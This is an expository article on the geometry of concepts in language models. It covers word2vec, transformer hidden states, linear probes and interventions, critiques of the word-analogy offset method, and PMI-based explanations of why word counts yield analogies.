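# The geometry of concepts in language models and what probing reveals about it

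## Word vectors, hidden states and probes

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word that could come next. It represents each word and each intermediate result as a vector, which is a list of numbers of fixed length. Just as three numbers specify a point in a room, four thousand numbers specify a point in a space of four thousand dimensions. Researchers can therefore ask geometrical questions about these vectors, such as whether words with related meanings lie close together or whether the twelve months form a ring. This research grew rapidly after the finding in 2013 that the vector for king, minus the one for man, plus the one for woman, comes out near the one for queen. Much of the later work relies on probing, in which a researcher records a model's internal vectors and trains a small second model to predict some property of the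 text from them, such as which language it is written in.

### Counting neighbours

The idea that makes word vectors possible is older than the computers that could exploit it. In the 1950s the linguists Joos, Harris and Firth noticed that synonyms tend to turn up in the same surroundings, and the general claim that words in similar contexts have similar meanings became known as the distributional hypothesis. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, illustrate it with the word ongchoi. Someone who has never met the word, but sees it sautéed with garlic and served over rice, will guess that it is a leafy green, because spinach and chard occur in the same places. (It is a kind of water spinach.)

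Counting turns this guess into arithmetic. Take one snippet of text for each of four words, look at the four words on either side, and count how often "a", "computer" and "pie" appear there. Jurafsky and Martin get these vectors:

| Word | Times near "a" | Times near "computer" | Times near "pie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| cherry | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| information | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| digital | 0 | 1 | 0 |

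One way to compare two rows is to take their *dot product*, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results, $v \cdot w = \sum_i v_i w_i$. For cherry and strawberry that gives 1×0 + 0×0 + 1×2 = 2, and for cherry and digital it gives 0, since the two words share no context.

The *Euclidean distance* is the straight-line distance between the points, $\sqrt{\sum_i (v_i - w_i)^2}$. Cherry is √(1+0+1) ≈ 1.41 from strawberry and √(1+1+1) ≈ 1.73 from digital.

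*Cosine similarity* is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, where a vector's length is its distance from the origin. Cherry has length √2 and strawberry has length 2, so their cosine is 2/(√2 × 2) ≈ 0.71 and the angle between them is 45 degrees. Cherry and digital have a cosine of 0, so they are at right angles.

On this toy table cherry is closer to strawberry by every measure, but on real counts the measures can give different results. Jurafsky and Martin give Wikipedia counts for the contexts "pie", "data" and "computer", in which cherry is (442, 8, 2), digital is (5, 1683, 1670) and information is (5, 3982, 3325). The cosine of information with digital is 0.996 and with cherry 0.018, which fits the words' meanings. But the straight-line distance from digital to information is about 2,833, while the distance from digital to cherry is only about 2,404.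 This happens because information is a common word with large counts, so its vector is more than twice as long as the one for digital, though the two point in almost the same direction. Cosine similarity ignores length, which is why it became the usual measure, though it has faults of its own.

Count vectors are unwieldy, with one entry for every word in a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000, nearly all of them zero. The word2vec program, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues released in 2013, learns short vectors instead, typically of 50 to 1,000 numbers. It starts from random vectors and slides through a text. When apricot appears next to jam, the program treats the pair as a true example, and it pairs apricot with a few randomly drawn words, say Tolstoy and matrix, as false ones. Each word has a second vector for its role as a neighbour. Writing $w$ for the vector of apricot, $c$ for the neighbour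 vector of jam and $n_k$ for those of the random words, one step of learning is

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,[1-\sigma(c\cdot w)]\,c \;-\; \eta\sum_k \sigma(n_k\cdot w)\,n_k ,$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words: add a little of jam to apricot, subtract a little of Tolstoy and matrix, and take smaller steps as the predictions improve. Peach also occurs next to jam, so peach receives some of the same additions. Over billions of words, two words with the same neighbours get pushed in much the same directions and end up near each other.

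That argument is plausible but informal. In *word2vec Explained*, Goldberg and Levy (2014) wrote that they "don't really know" why the method produces good vectors, and they called their own version of the argument "very hand-wavy".

### From embedding to unembedding

Word2vec assigns one vector to the word "bank", whether it means a financial institution or the side of a river. Modern language models start with a vector of this kind and then change it to fit the sentence. Nearly all of them are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. Most later work on their geometry relies on the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

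The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token in a table. The vector it finds there is the token's *embedding*. This vector becomes the starting value of the *residual stream*, a running vector at each token position. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. A layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network, transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, write the result after layer $\ell$ as

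$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and each term in the sum is what one part of one layer added. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) The vector $h_\ell$ at one position is a *hidden state*. In "river bank" and "savings bank" the token bank has the same embedding, but attention brings in different material from the word before it, so the hidden states differ.

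After the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, the *unembedding*, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The score of a token is the dot product of its row with the hidden state. A function called softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum to give probabilities:

$$P(y \mid \text{text}) \propto \exp(h \cdot u_y),$$

with $u_y$ the row for token $y$. Along the way the content of the stream changes character. According to a 2026 paper from Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the stream at the first layer encodes little more than which token is present, and at the last layer it holds a prediction of the next one.

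A transformer therefore contains three kinds of vectors, and a claim about "the vector for queen" is ambiguous unless we know which kind it refers to. In the larger of the two models described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each vector of any of these kinds has 2,880 numbers.

| Kind of vector | One for each | Number in gpt-oss-120b on a 1,000-token text |
|---|---|---|
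| embedding | token in the vocabulary | 201,088 |
| hidden state | position in the text, at each of 36 layers | 36,000 |
| row of the unembedding | token in the vocabulary | 201,088 |

The embedding and unembedding tables are separate. Together they would need 2 × 201,088 × 2,880 ≈ 1.16 billion numbers, which matches the figure on OpenAI's card. Elhage and colleagues use a transformer with no layers to explain why the second table does not undo the first. Such a model multiplies the embedding directly by the unembedding, and the best it can do is reproduce how often one token follows another. Given "Barack", it therefore gives "Obama" a high score, whereas an exact inverse would return "Barack".

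Terminology varies between papers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) uses "embedding" for the vector that represents the whole preceding context, which is a hidden state as defined above.

Elhage and colleagues point out that the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. One could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get the same outputs, so the 57th number in a hidden state need not mean anything by itself. Rotation preserves lengths, distances and angles, which is one reason to study how points in the stream are arranged instead of single coordinates.

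Some recent models keep several vectors at each position instead of a single stream. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, keeps four vectors of 7,168 numbers each and learns how to mix them. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, describe designs of this type as increasingly common in frontier models. In the DeepSeek model, "the hidden state" could mean all 28,672 numbers or the blend of 7,168 that the next layer receives, and findings about ordinary transformers may not carry over unchanged.

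### Pictures of high-dimensional spaces

Nobody can look at a space of 2,880 dimensions, so researchers flatten it. The commonest linear method is *principal component analysis* (PCA). It first subtracts the average $\bar{x}$ from all the points $x_i$, then finds the direction along which they vary most,

$$u_1 = \arg\max_{|u|=1} \sum_i \big(u\cdot(x_i-\bar{x})\big)^2 ,$$

then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Plotting each point's position along the first two directions gives a flat picture. The practice predates language models of the current kind by decades. Barez and colleagues trace it to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 used PCA to follow the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word.

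PCA can also show how many dimensions account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. Elhage and colleagues applied it to the token embeddings and unembeddings of large models and found that most of the variation fell within a relatively small fraction of the available dimensions.

It is easy to read too much into PCA plots. Projecting points onto perpendicular axes can shrink the distances between them but never stretch them. Two clusters that are separate in a plot are therefore at least that far apart in the full space, but two that overlap may be far apart in a direction the plot leaves out. In the table of counts above, dropping the "pie" column puts strawberry at (0, 0), as if it had no neighbours. With thousands of dimensions, the loss can be nearly total. If a cloud of points spreads evenly through 4,096 dimensions, any two dimensions hold about 0.05% of its variation. A plot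 is hard to assess without this share. Even with it, the first two components may reflect something uninteresting, such as word frequency, while the concept of interest is in the fortieth.

A projection can be even more misleading when the researcher chooses it. For almost any twelve points in 4,096 dimensions, some linear map to the plane will produce any desired pattern, including a ring of months in calendar order. PCA gives some protection because it doesn't use the month labels. Testing the map on new data gives more protection, since a map derived from some sentences should place the months from other sentences on the same ring. The other popular method, t-SNE, is non-linear. It tries to keep near neighbours together at the expense of larger distances, so the gaps between its clusters are unreliable.

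### Probes and interventions

A probe replaces the eye with a measurement. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who worked on image recognition, introduced the linear form that is still standard. Freeze the network, record the hidden state $h$ at one layer for many labelled inputs, and train a classifier

$$\text{softmax}(Wh+b)$$

to predict the label. Only $W$ and $b$ change in training. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed throughout the network, since taking the reading leaves the network as it was.

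For a yes-or-no property, the formula reduces to $\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$, with a single weight vector $w$. The dot product measures how far each hidden state lies along the direction $w$, which connects probing to geometry. For example, a probe for the property "is a fruit" with $w = (0, -1, 1)$ and $b = 0$ can be applied to the four count vectors. It gives strawberry σ(2) ≈ 0.88, cherry σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and digital and information both σ(−1) ≈ 0.27, so a threshold of one half classifies all four correctly. A real probe would learn its weights from examples and need to be tested on different ones, because a linear probe with more dimensions than training examples can nearly always fit its training labels perfectly, even random ones.

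Alain and Bengio put a linear probe after each of the sixteen blocks of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes. The probe's error fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. No layer can add information about the photograph, because each one computes its output from the previous layer's output, but the classes became easier to separate with a linear boundary as depth increased. They also probed an untrained network on handwritten digits, and its random layers alone reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A good score can therefore depend partly on the input and the probe, and very little on what the network has learned.

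Language-model researchers adopted the probing method almost unchanged. *Undercurrent* (2026), a paper on running probes inside live systems, describes the residual stream as the standard place to put them. It also notes the long-standing concern that a probe may learn the task itself instead of reading what the model already represents. Even a probe that avoids this problem shows only that the hidden state correlates with the label.

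To find out whether the model's output depends on what the probe found, a researcher has to change the hidden state and watch what happens. This is an *intervention*, and in its simplest form it is one line:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,v .$$

Park and colleagues consider the openings "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Let $v$ be the hidden state of the second minus that of the first, and suppose we add $c\,v$ to the hidden state $h$ while the model processes the first. If $v$ captures gender and the model uses it, "queen" should become more likely relative to "king". At the last layer, we can calculate the effect by hand. The logarithm of the ratio of queen's probability to king's is $h\cdot(u_{\text{queen}}-u_{\text{king}})$, so the intervention changes it by $c\,v\cdot(u_{\text{queen}}-u_{\text{king}})$. At earlier layers, the rest of the network transforms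 the altered vector, so we have to run the model to find the effect.

### Three questions about any finding

A claim about the geometry of a concept can be about one or more of three separate questions: whether the information is present, what shape it has, and whether the model uses it.

A successful probe mainly shows that a model represents a concept, and doesn't establish the shape of that representation. Suppose the months lie on a ring. A straight line through the middle separates the summer half from the winter half, so a linear probe for season would score perfectly. Someone who looked only at the score might conclude that season is a direction and miss the ring. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have found some concepts along straight directions and others on curved surfaces of a few dimensions.

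Use is the hardest of the three to establish. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for a structure that both predicts a concept and affects the model's behaviour when altered, so a probe alone can't show that a structure is a feature. They also caution that, although pushing hidden states along one particular direction can make a model refuse requests or stop refusing them, refusal may also depend on undiscovered structures in other layers.

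## Word analogies as vector arithmetic, 2013 to 2020

The king and queen example comes from work on a recurrent network, a type of language model that reads text one word at a time and carries a single summary vector forward. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, trained such networks on 320 million words of broadcast news. At word number $t$ the network computes its new summary as

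$$s(t) = \sigma\big(U\,w(t) + W\,s(t-1)\big),$$

where $w(t)$ is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place of the current word. Multiplying the matrix $U$ by that list picks out one column of $U$, so each column serves as the vector of one word. Training adjusted these columns only to improve the prediction of the next word. Yet the differences between them repeated: apple minus apples was roughly equal to car minus cars, and so was family minus families.

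### The offset method

Mikolov and colleagues used this regularity to answer questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" They scaled every word vector to length 1 and computed

$$y = x_b - x_a + x_c .$$

The difference $x_b - x_a$ is the *offset* of the example pair. Adding it to $x_c$ gives $y$, the fourth corner of a parallelogram whose other corners are the vectors of the three given words. Given man, woman and king, the result should be queen. In practice no word lies exactly at $y$, so the method returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with $y$.

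The main test had 8,000 questions about grammar, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?" The best vectors produced the right word 39.6% of the time, while guessing would succeed a small fraction of 1% of the time. Latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older method that compresses a table of word counts, reached at most 16.5% on the same training text. Part of the gap is due to size. The best vectors had 1,600 numbers and combined several systems, while LSA did best with 320 numbers. Vectors of that size from a network scored 28.5%.

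They tested relations of meaning with a task from SemEval-2012, a contest for language-processing systems. Given a few example pairs, such as clothing and shirt, a program ranks other pairs, such as dish and bowl, by how well they fit the same relation. The network's average rank correlation over 69 relations was 0.275, compared with 0.230 for the best earlier system. Both figures are low, since perfect agreement would be 1, but nobody had tuned the network for this task.

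### Word2vec and two sets of questions

Recurrent networks were slow to train, and one took about eight weeks on a single processor. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) removed the hidden layer that required most of the computation. The resulting method, word2vec, has two variants. The *continuous bag-of-words* model (CBOW) predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors. *Skip-gram* predicts the neighbours from the word, as in the example of apricot and jam.

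They also wrote a larger test, now known as the Google analogy set. It has 8,869 questions about meaning (Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?) and 10,675 about grammar, in fourteen categories. Only an exact match counts as correct, so a synonym is an error. With the same training text and vectors of 640 numbers, the models compared as follows:

| Model | Meaning (% correct) | Grammar (% correct) |
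|---|---|---|
| recurrent network | 9 | 36 |
| CBOW | 24 | 64 |
| skip-gram | 55 | 59 |

Skip-gram vectors with 1,000 dimensions, trained on six billion words, gave the correct answer to 65.6% of the full set of analogy questions. The errors were often near misses. Given Berlusconi and Silvio as the example pair, one model completed Obama with Barack but Putin with Medvedev. Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using the offset of one, raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, which suggests that a single pair gives a noisy estimate of the relation.

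A high total on the Google set can mislead because its questions are unevenly spread. Two of the fourteen categories test the same relation, between a capital city and its country, and make up 57% of the questions about meaning. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built a more balanced alternative, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), with forty relations of fifty word pairs each. Ten relations are inflectional (follow and followed), ten derivational (able and unable), ten encyclopedic (Athens and Greece) and ten lexicographic, such as synonyms and opposites. They trained GloVe, a 2014 method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence counts, and it scored 80.4% on the Google set but 28.5% on BATS. Word vectors that they derived from counts by another method produced mistakes such as completing "cherry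 is to red as potato is to" with "potatoes" instead of a colour.

### The arithmetic as a comparison of words

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that the offset method is equivalent to something more mundane. Write $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the vectors of the three given words and $x$ for that of a candidate answer, all of length 1. The cosine of $x$ with $b - a + c$ is their dot product divided by the length of $b - a + c$. That length is the same for every candidate, so we can drop it without changing the winner, and what remains is

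$$x\cdot(b-a+c) = \cos(x,b) - \cos(x,a) + \cos(x,c).$$

The method therefore looks for a word that resembles b and c but not a. Levy and Goldberg called this rule *3CosAdd*.

One weakness of a sum is that a single large term can decide it. Take "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?" In vectors made from word counts, the candidates Mosul and Iraq have these similarities to the three given words:

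| Candidate | England | London | Baghdad | Sum (3CosAdd) | Product (3CosMul) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| Iraq | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

Mosul wins the sum because it is closer to Baghdad. Its lead there is only 18%, though, whereas Iraq is 58% more similar to England, as one would expect of a country. Levy and Goldberg's alternative, *3CosMul*, compares ratios instead of differences:

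$$\frac{\cos(x,b)\,\cos(x,c)}{\cos(x,a)+0.001}.$$

The small constant prevents division by zero. On the Google set, the method raised the score of word2vec vectors from 62.7% to 66.7%, and that of count vectors, which involve no neural network, from 45.1% to 68.2%. The regularities must therefore already be present in the counts, and theorists have since tried to derive them from the counts.

Levy and Goldberg also tried a purer test of parallelism, which they called *PairDirection*. It picks the candidate for which $x - c$ points most nearly in the direction of $b - a$, and ignores how far $x$ is from $c$. They found, and the earlier team confirmed, that the 2013 SemEval result had used this rule and not the one in the paper. It works well when given a short list of related pairs, but when any word in the vocabulary can be the answer, word2vec's accuracy on the Google set falls from 62.7%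 to 14.5%. For man, woman and king, the direction alone is likely to lead to a female word, but not necessarily to a royal one. Most of the method's success on these unrestricted questions therefore depends on the answer being close to the third word.

### Linzen's baselines

The word2vec paper mentions in parentheses that "we discard the input question words during this search". Nearly all later studies kept this rule. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) removed it and tested skip-gram vectors on the Google analogy questions. The nearest word to $b - a + c$ was c in 93% of cases and b in another 5%. For example, the nearest word to woman − man + king would typically be king.

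Linzen grants that a person who understands the task would also rule out the three given words. But when the solver applies this rule, a correct answer no longer shows that the offset produced it. To see how much the offset contributes, Linzen kept the rule and compared the method with baselines that use less information or use it wrongly. One ignores the example pair and returns the nearest neighbour of c. Another ignores only a and looks for a word close to both b and c. A third subtracts the offset instead of adding it.

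On plurals, taking the nearest neighbour of c was right 70% of the time, and even subtracting the offset instead of adding it worked in 45% of cases. A question such as "banana is to bananas as dollar is to what?" may therefore measure little more than whether a plural lies near its singular. Over all fourteen categories, the offset method averaged 60%, compared with 24% for the nearest neighbour of c and 31% for the baseline without a. The offset helped in every category, but the size of the gain varied widely between categories and between sets of vectors. Of the three sets that Linzen tried, skip-gram vectors trained with a narrow window of two words on either side had the lowest overall accuracy, 53%, but the largest margin over the baselines.

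Linzen also reversed each question as a check. If the word vectors form a parallelogram, the offset from Illinois to Chicago should work as well as the offset from Chicago to Illinois. Accuracy fell by 0.11 on average, and from 0.69 to 0.17 for US cities and their states.

That category could never have had constant offsets, because if adding the same vector to Chicago and to another Illinois city gave Illinois both times, the two cities would have the same vector. The reversed questions are also unfair, since a state such as California has many cities and only one counts as correct. Neither problem applies to the best-known capitals, since each country has one capital, yet the score there still dropped from 0.90 to 0.53. Across the categories, the changes in score correlated with changes in the nearest-neighbour baseline (0.72), which again suggests that a large part of what the test measures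 is how closely other words crowd around c and d.

Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found the same dependence in the BATS questions. Accuracy fell as the distance between a question's words grew, and in nearly 40% of the questions that the method got right, the target was among the ten nearest neighbours of the third word. They also noticed that the exclusion rule makes some questions impossible. For example, the correct answer to "snow is to white as sugar is to what?" is "white", which the rule forbids.

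### What is left after removing the test

These criticisms leave open whether the vectors lack the regularity or the test fails to measure it. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, separated the two possibilities. Let $o_1 = b - a$ be the offset of the example pair and $o_2 = d - c$ that of the pair to be completed, where $d$ is the correct answer. Leaving aside the lengths of the vectors, the score of the correct answer is

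$$(c+o_1)\cdot d \;=\; c\cdot d + o_1\cdot(c+o_2) \;=\; \underbrace{c\cdot d}_{\text{within-pair similarity}} + \underbrace{o_1\cdot o_2}_{\text{offset similarity}} + \; o_1\cdot c .$$

The term $o_1\cdot c$ does not involve $d$, so it does not affect which word is chosen as the answer. The choice depends on the similarity of the two offsets and the similarity of $c$ and $d$, but the test is meant to measure only the first. On BATS, with the word2vec vectors that Google released, the similarity of $c$ and $d$ was large for every type of relation. The similarity of the offsets was positive but almost always smaller.

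Similar algebra explains why the method usually returns c when it is free to do so. For vectors of length 1, the correct answer scores higher than c only if $(c+o_1)\cdot(d-c) > 0$, which works out as

$$o_1\cdot o_2 \;>\; 1 - \cos(c,d).$$

The squared length of $o_2$ is $2(1-\cos(c,d))$. If the two offsets are equally long, the condition therefore requires the angle between them to be less than 60 degrees (a cosine above one half), and measured offsets are rarely that close to parallel.

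Fournier and colleagues found that a typical offset is about as long as the word vectors. Adding the offset moves the result far from c, but in a direction where there are no words, so c often remains the nearest word. Rogers and colleagues had suspected instead that offsets are too short to move the result away from c.

Few offsets are parallel, then, but they might still share a direction to some extent. Fournier and colleagues proposed two measures of this. The *offset concentration score* (OCS) is the average cosine between the offsets of all $N$ pairs in a relation:

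$$\text{OCS} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i} \frac{o_i\cdot o_j}{\|o_i\|\,\|o_j\|}.$$

A high value doesn't show that the vectors encode the relation. If all countries lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, every offset from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, including the offset from France to Beijing. If the vectors encode "capital of", the offset from France to Paris should fit the common direction better than the offset from France to Beijing does.

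The *pairing consistency score* (PCS) tests for this. It keeps the first words of a relation, shuffles the second words so that every pair is wrong, and compares the cosines among the true offsets with those among the shuffled ones. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen cosine from the true set is higher than one from the shuffled set, averaged over fifty shuffles. A relation with no consistent pairing gets 0.5, and perfect separation gets 1. For the word2vec vectors the averages over each type of relation were:

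| Relations in BATS | OCS, true pairs | OCS, shuffled pairs | PCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| inflectional | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| derivational | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| encyclopedic | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| lexicographic | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Inflectional relations have a real common direction, and most of it disappears when the words are paired incorrectly. For encyclopedic relations, including the well-known example of capitals, 86% of the concentration remains after random pairing. Offsets between mismatched encyclopedic categories were even more concentrated (0.260) than the true ones. Encyclopedic offsets therefore mostly reflect a relation between two regions of the vector space rather than between particular words. These figures are averages over ten relations, so a single relation may be more consistent than its group.

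In the best case, an OCS of 0.295 over fifty pairs means that the offsets have an average cosine of about 0.56 with their mean direction, an angle of about 56 degrees. Most of each offset is therefore specific to its own pair of words. This fits the 2013 finding that averaging ten examples helped, since averaging cancels much of the variation that the pairs do not share.

The standard test can rank sets of word vectors in the wrong order. On inflection, word2vec scores 0.686 on this test, while Numberbatch, a set of vectors that draws on a hand-built database of common knowledge, scores only 0.360. But Numberbatch has the higher pairing consistency, 0.924 against 0.851. Fournier and colleagues concluded that researchers should abandon the arithmetic test, but that several popular sets of word vectors do encode linguistic regularities. Their evidence supports both conclusions if "encode" means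 that the offsets tend to point in similar directions, not that the word pairs form parallelograms.

### Sentences and large models

The method needs only vectors, so researchers have also applied it to whole sentences. Zhu and de Melo (2020), in *Sentence Analogies*, placed the Google word pairs in templates such as "I've never been to Amman" and "I've never been to Jordan". Representing each sentence as the average of its words' GloVe vectors scored 81.9% with the exclusion rule and 40.9% without it. The larger version of BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, scored 66.4% and 23.8%.

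Averaging word vectors has an arithmetical advantage here, because when two sentences of equal length differ in one word, the offset between their averages is the offset between those words divided by the number of words. It had no such advantage when Zhu and de Melo tested negation, with pairs like "There is no man frying a tortilla" and "A man is frying a tortilla". The task was to choose the correct sentence from a short list with distractors. Averaged GloVe vectors got 2% right and the larger BERT 36%. Versions of BERT that other researchers had trained further to compare sentences got less than 1%, worse than random choice, because they regularly chose a distractor with an added "not".

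Newer and larger models have not consistently made the parallelograms more regular. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) fed single words to several models and tested the final hidden states on BATS with the exclusion rule. Two models built to turn text into vectors for search and comparison, OpenAI's ada-002 (0.41) and a Google model (0.40), scored highest with 3CosAdd. GloVe scored 0.35 and word2vec 0.32. Llama 3, Meta's eight-billion-parameter model trained to predict the next token, scored 0.05.

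Llama 3's hidden state at the last layer mainly encodes a prediction of the next token, and a single word provides little context for that prediction. Testing analogies on these hidden states therefore doesn't show that Llama 3 encodes less about capitals and plurals than word2vec. Park and colleagues had already looked for offsets in the unembedding, where each token has a fixed vector.

The same comparison also shows that a relation can be present in the vectors without being an offset. Mahajan and colleagues included a method called LRCos, which trains a classifier to recognise words of the right kind (capitals, say) and combines its output with similarity to the third word. With the same GloVe vectors, accuracy rose from 0.35 with 3CosAdd to 0.49 with LRCos. For SBERT, one of the sentence models derived from BERT, it rose from 0.24 to 0.49. Part of the gain comes from extra information,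 because LRCos learns from many pairs and 3CosAdd uses only one. But averaging the offsets of many pairs, which also uses that extra information, raised GloVe's accuracy only to 0.43.

These questions also may not involve analogy in the ordinary sense. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, point out that anyone can complete "try is to trying as zoop is to what?" without knowing what zoop means. In the psychological theory they describe, an analogy connects different things that have similar relations, as when an electron orbits a nucleus and a planet orbits the sun. The offset method is most accurate in nearly the opposite case, when the vectors for all the words are close together.

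Current models can also answer analogy questions in words. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) compared their answers with people's on 846 unfinished analogies by averaging the GloVe vectors of all the answers to each one. The mean cosine similarity was 0.898 between the averages from two random halves of the human answers, and 0.825 between those from people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the closest model. The GloVe vectors come from outside the models and represent only the words they produced, so the result does not show how the models' own hidden states are arranged.

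## Why word counts produce analogies, 2014 to 2026

Word counts contain the regularities behind analogies, which is surprising because each count involves only two words and an analogy involves four. The explanations researchers have proposed since 2014 differ mainly in their assumptions.

### Pointwise mutual information

Raw counts depend heavily on how common each word is. *Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

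$$\text{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}=\log\frac{\#(w,c)\cdot|D|}{\#(w)\cdot\#(c)} .$$

Here $\#(w,c)$ is the number of times $c$ appears within a few words of $w$, and $|D|$ is the number of all such pairs in the text. Suppose a small text yields 10,000 pairs, and king is the first word in 100 of them:

| Neighbour | Pairs with this neighbour | Expected with king | Observed with king | PMI |
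|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | log 1 = 0 |
| throne | 50 | 0.5 | 5 | log 10 ≈ 2.30 |
| engine | 200 | 2 | 1 | log 0.5 ≈ −0.69 |

"The" occurs next to king more often than "throne" does, but only as often as chance predicts, so its PMI is zero.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that word2vec approximates a table of such values without ever computing one. The skip-gram version of word2vec learns to tell true pairs from random ones, and it draws $k$ random pairs for every true pair. In the small text above, king and throne form 5 true pairs. With $k=5$, the pair also comes up about 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 times among the random ones. The program's estimate that a pair is true is $\sigma(w\cdot c)$, and the best possible estimate is the actual proportion, 5/(5 + 2.5) = 2/3. The dot product that gives 2/3 is log 2 ≈ 0.69, which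 equals log 10 − log 5. In general, the best value is

$$w\cdot c=\text{PMI}(w,c)-\log k .$$

If we stack the word vectors into a matrix $W$ and the neighbour vectors into a matrix $C$, the product $WC^\top$ is the whole PMI table, shifted by a constant. Word2vec therefore *factorises* the table, meaning it finds two narrow matrices whose product approximates a very large one.

The equation holds exactly only if each dot product can reach its best value independently of the others, which generally requires vectors with about as many dimensions as there are words in the vocabulary. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia text had 189,533 distinct words, so the table has about 36 billion cells, while two sets of 1,000-dimensional vectors contain only about 380 million numbers. Word2vec therefore only approximates the table, with smaller errors on frequent pairs because they contribute more to its training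 objective.

This weighting seems to matter for analogies. Levy and Goldberg also set all negative cells in the table to zero, since a pair that never occurs has a PMI of minus infinity, and then factorised the table directly with a standard method that gives every cell equal weight. The resulting vectors matched human ratings of word similarity at least as well as word2vec's, but did worse on analogies, particularly grammatical ones.

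### From ratios to offsets

The next step concerns differences between words. Since PMI is also $\log\,[p(c\mid w)/p(c)]$, subtracting one word's value from another's leaves a ratio:

$$\text{PMI}(\text{king},c)-\text{PMI}(\text{queen},c)=\log\frac{p(c\mid\text{king})}{p(c\mid\text{queen})} .$$

In *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations*, a thesis that summarises the early explanations, Lee (2015) writes that this ratio is close to 1 for neighbouring words such as "sleep" and "food". It departs from 1 for words associated with a gender, such as "he", "dress" and "Henry". The ratio for "man" and "woman" should depart from 1 for mostly the same words.

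If the two ratios are equal for every neighbour, the vectors form a parallelogram. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, give a short proof for word2vec vectors that reproduce the table exactly. Equal ratios mean that

$$c\cdot\big[(\text{king}-\text{queen})-(\text{man}-\text{woman})\big]=0$$

for every neighbour vector $c$. As long as the neighbour vectors do not all lie in some smaller subspace, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so the two offsets must be identical.

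The proof does not explain why the ratios should match, and for some neighbours they don't. "Elizabeth", for example, is surely a better clue to "queen" over "king" than to "woman" over "man". The proof also assumes an exact factorisation, but real word vectors compress the table severely.

### A random walk through topics

*RAND-WALK* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2015) is mainly about compression. It models a text as coming from a point $c_t$ that represents the current topic. The point drifts slowly through a space of $d$ dimensions, so two neighbouring words come from almost the same topic. At each step, the probability of producing word $w$ is proportional to $\exp(c_t\cdot v_w)$, where $v_w$ is the word's vector, so words whose vectors point towards the topic are more likely.

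To find how often two words occur together, we average over all the directions in which the topic could lie. If the word vectors spread evenly in all directions, the average depends only on the length of the sum of the two vectors:

$$\log p(w,w')\approx\frac{\|v_w+v_{w'}\|^2}{2d}-2\log Z,\qquad \log p(w)\approx\frac{\|v_w\|^2}{2d}-\log Z ,$$

where $Z$ is a constant. Subtracting the logarithms of the two single-word probabilities from that of the pair cancels $Z$ and the squared lengths, which leaves

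$$\text{PMI}(w,w')\approx\frac{v_w\cdot v_{w'}}{d}.$$

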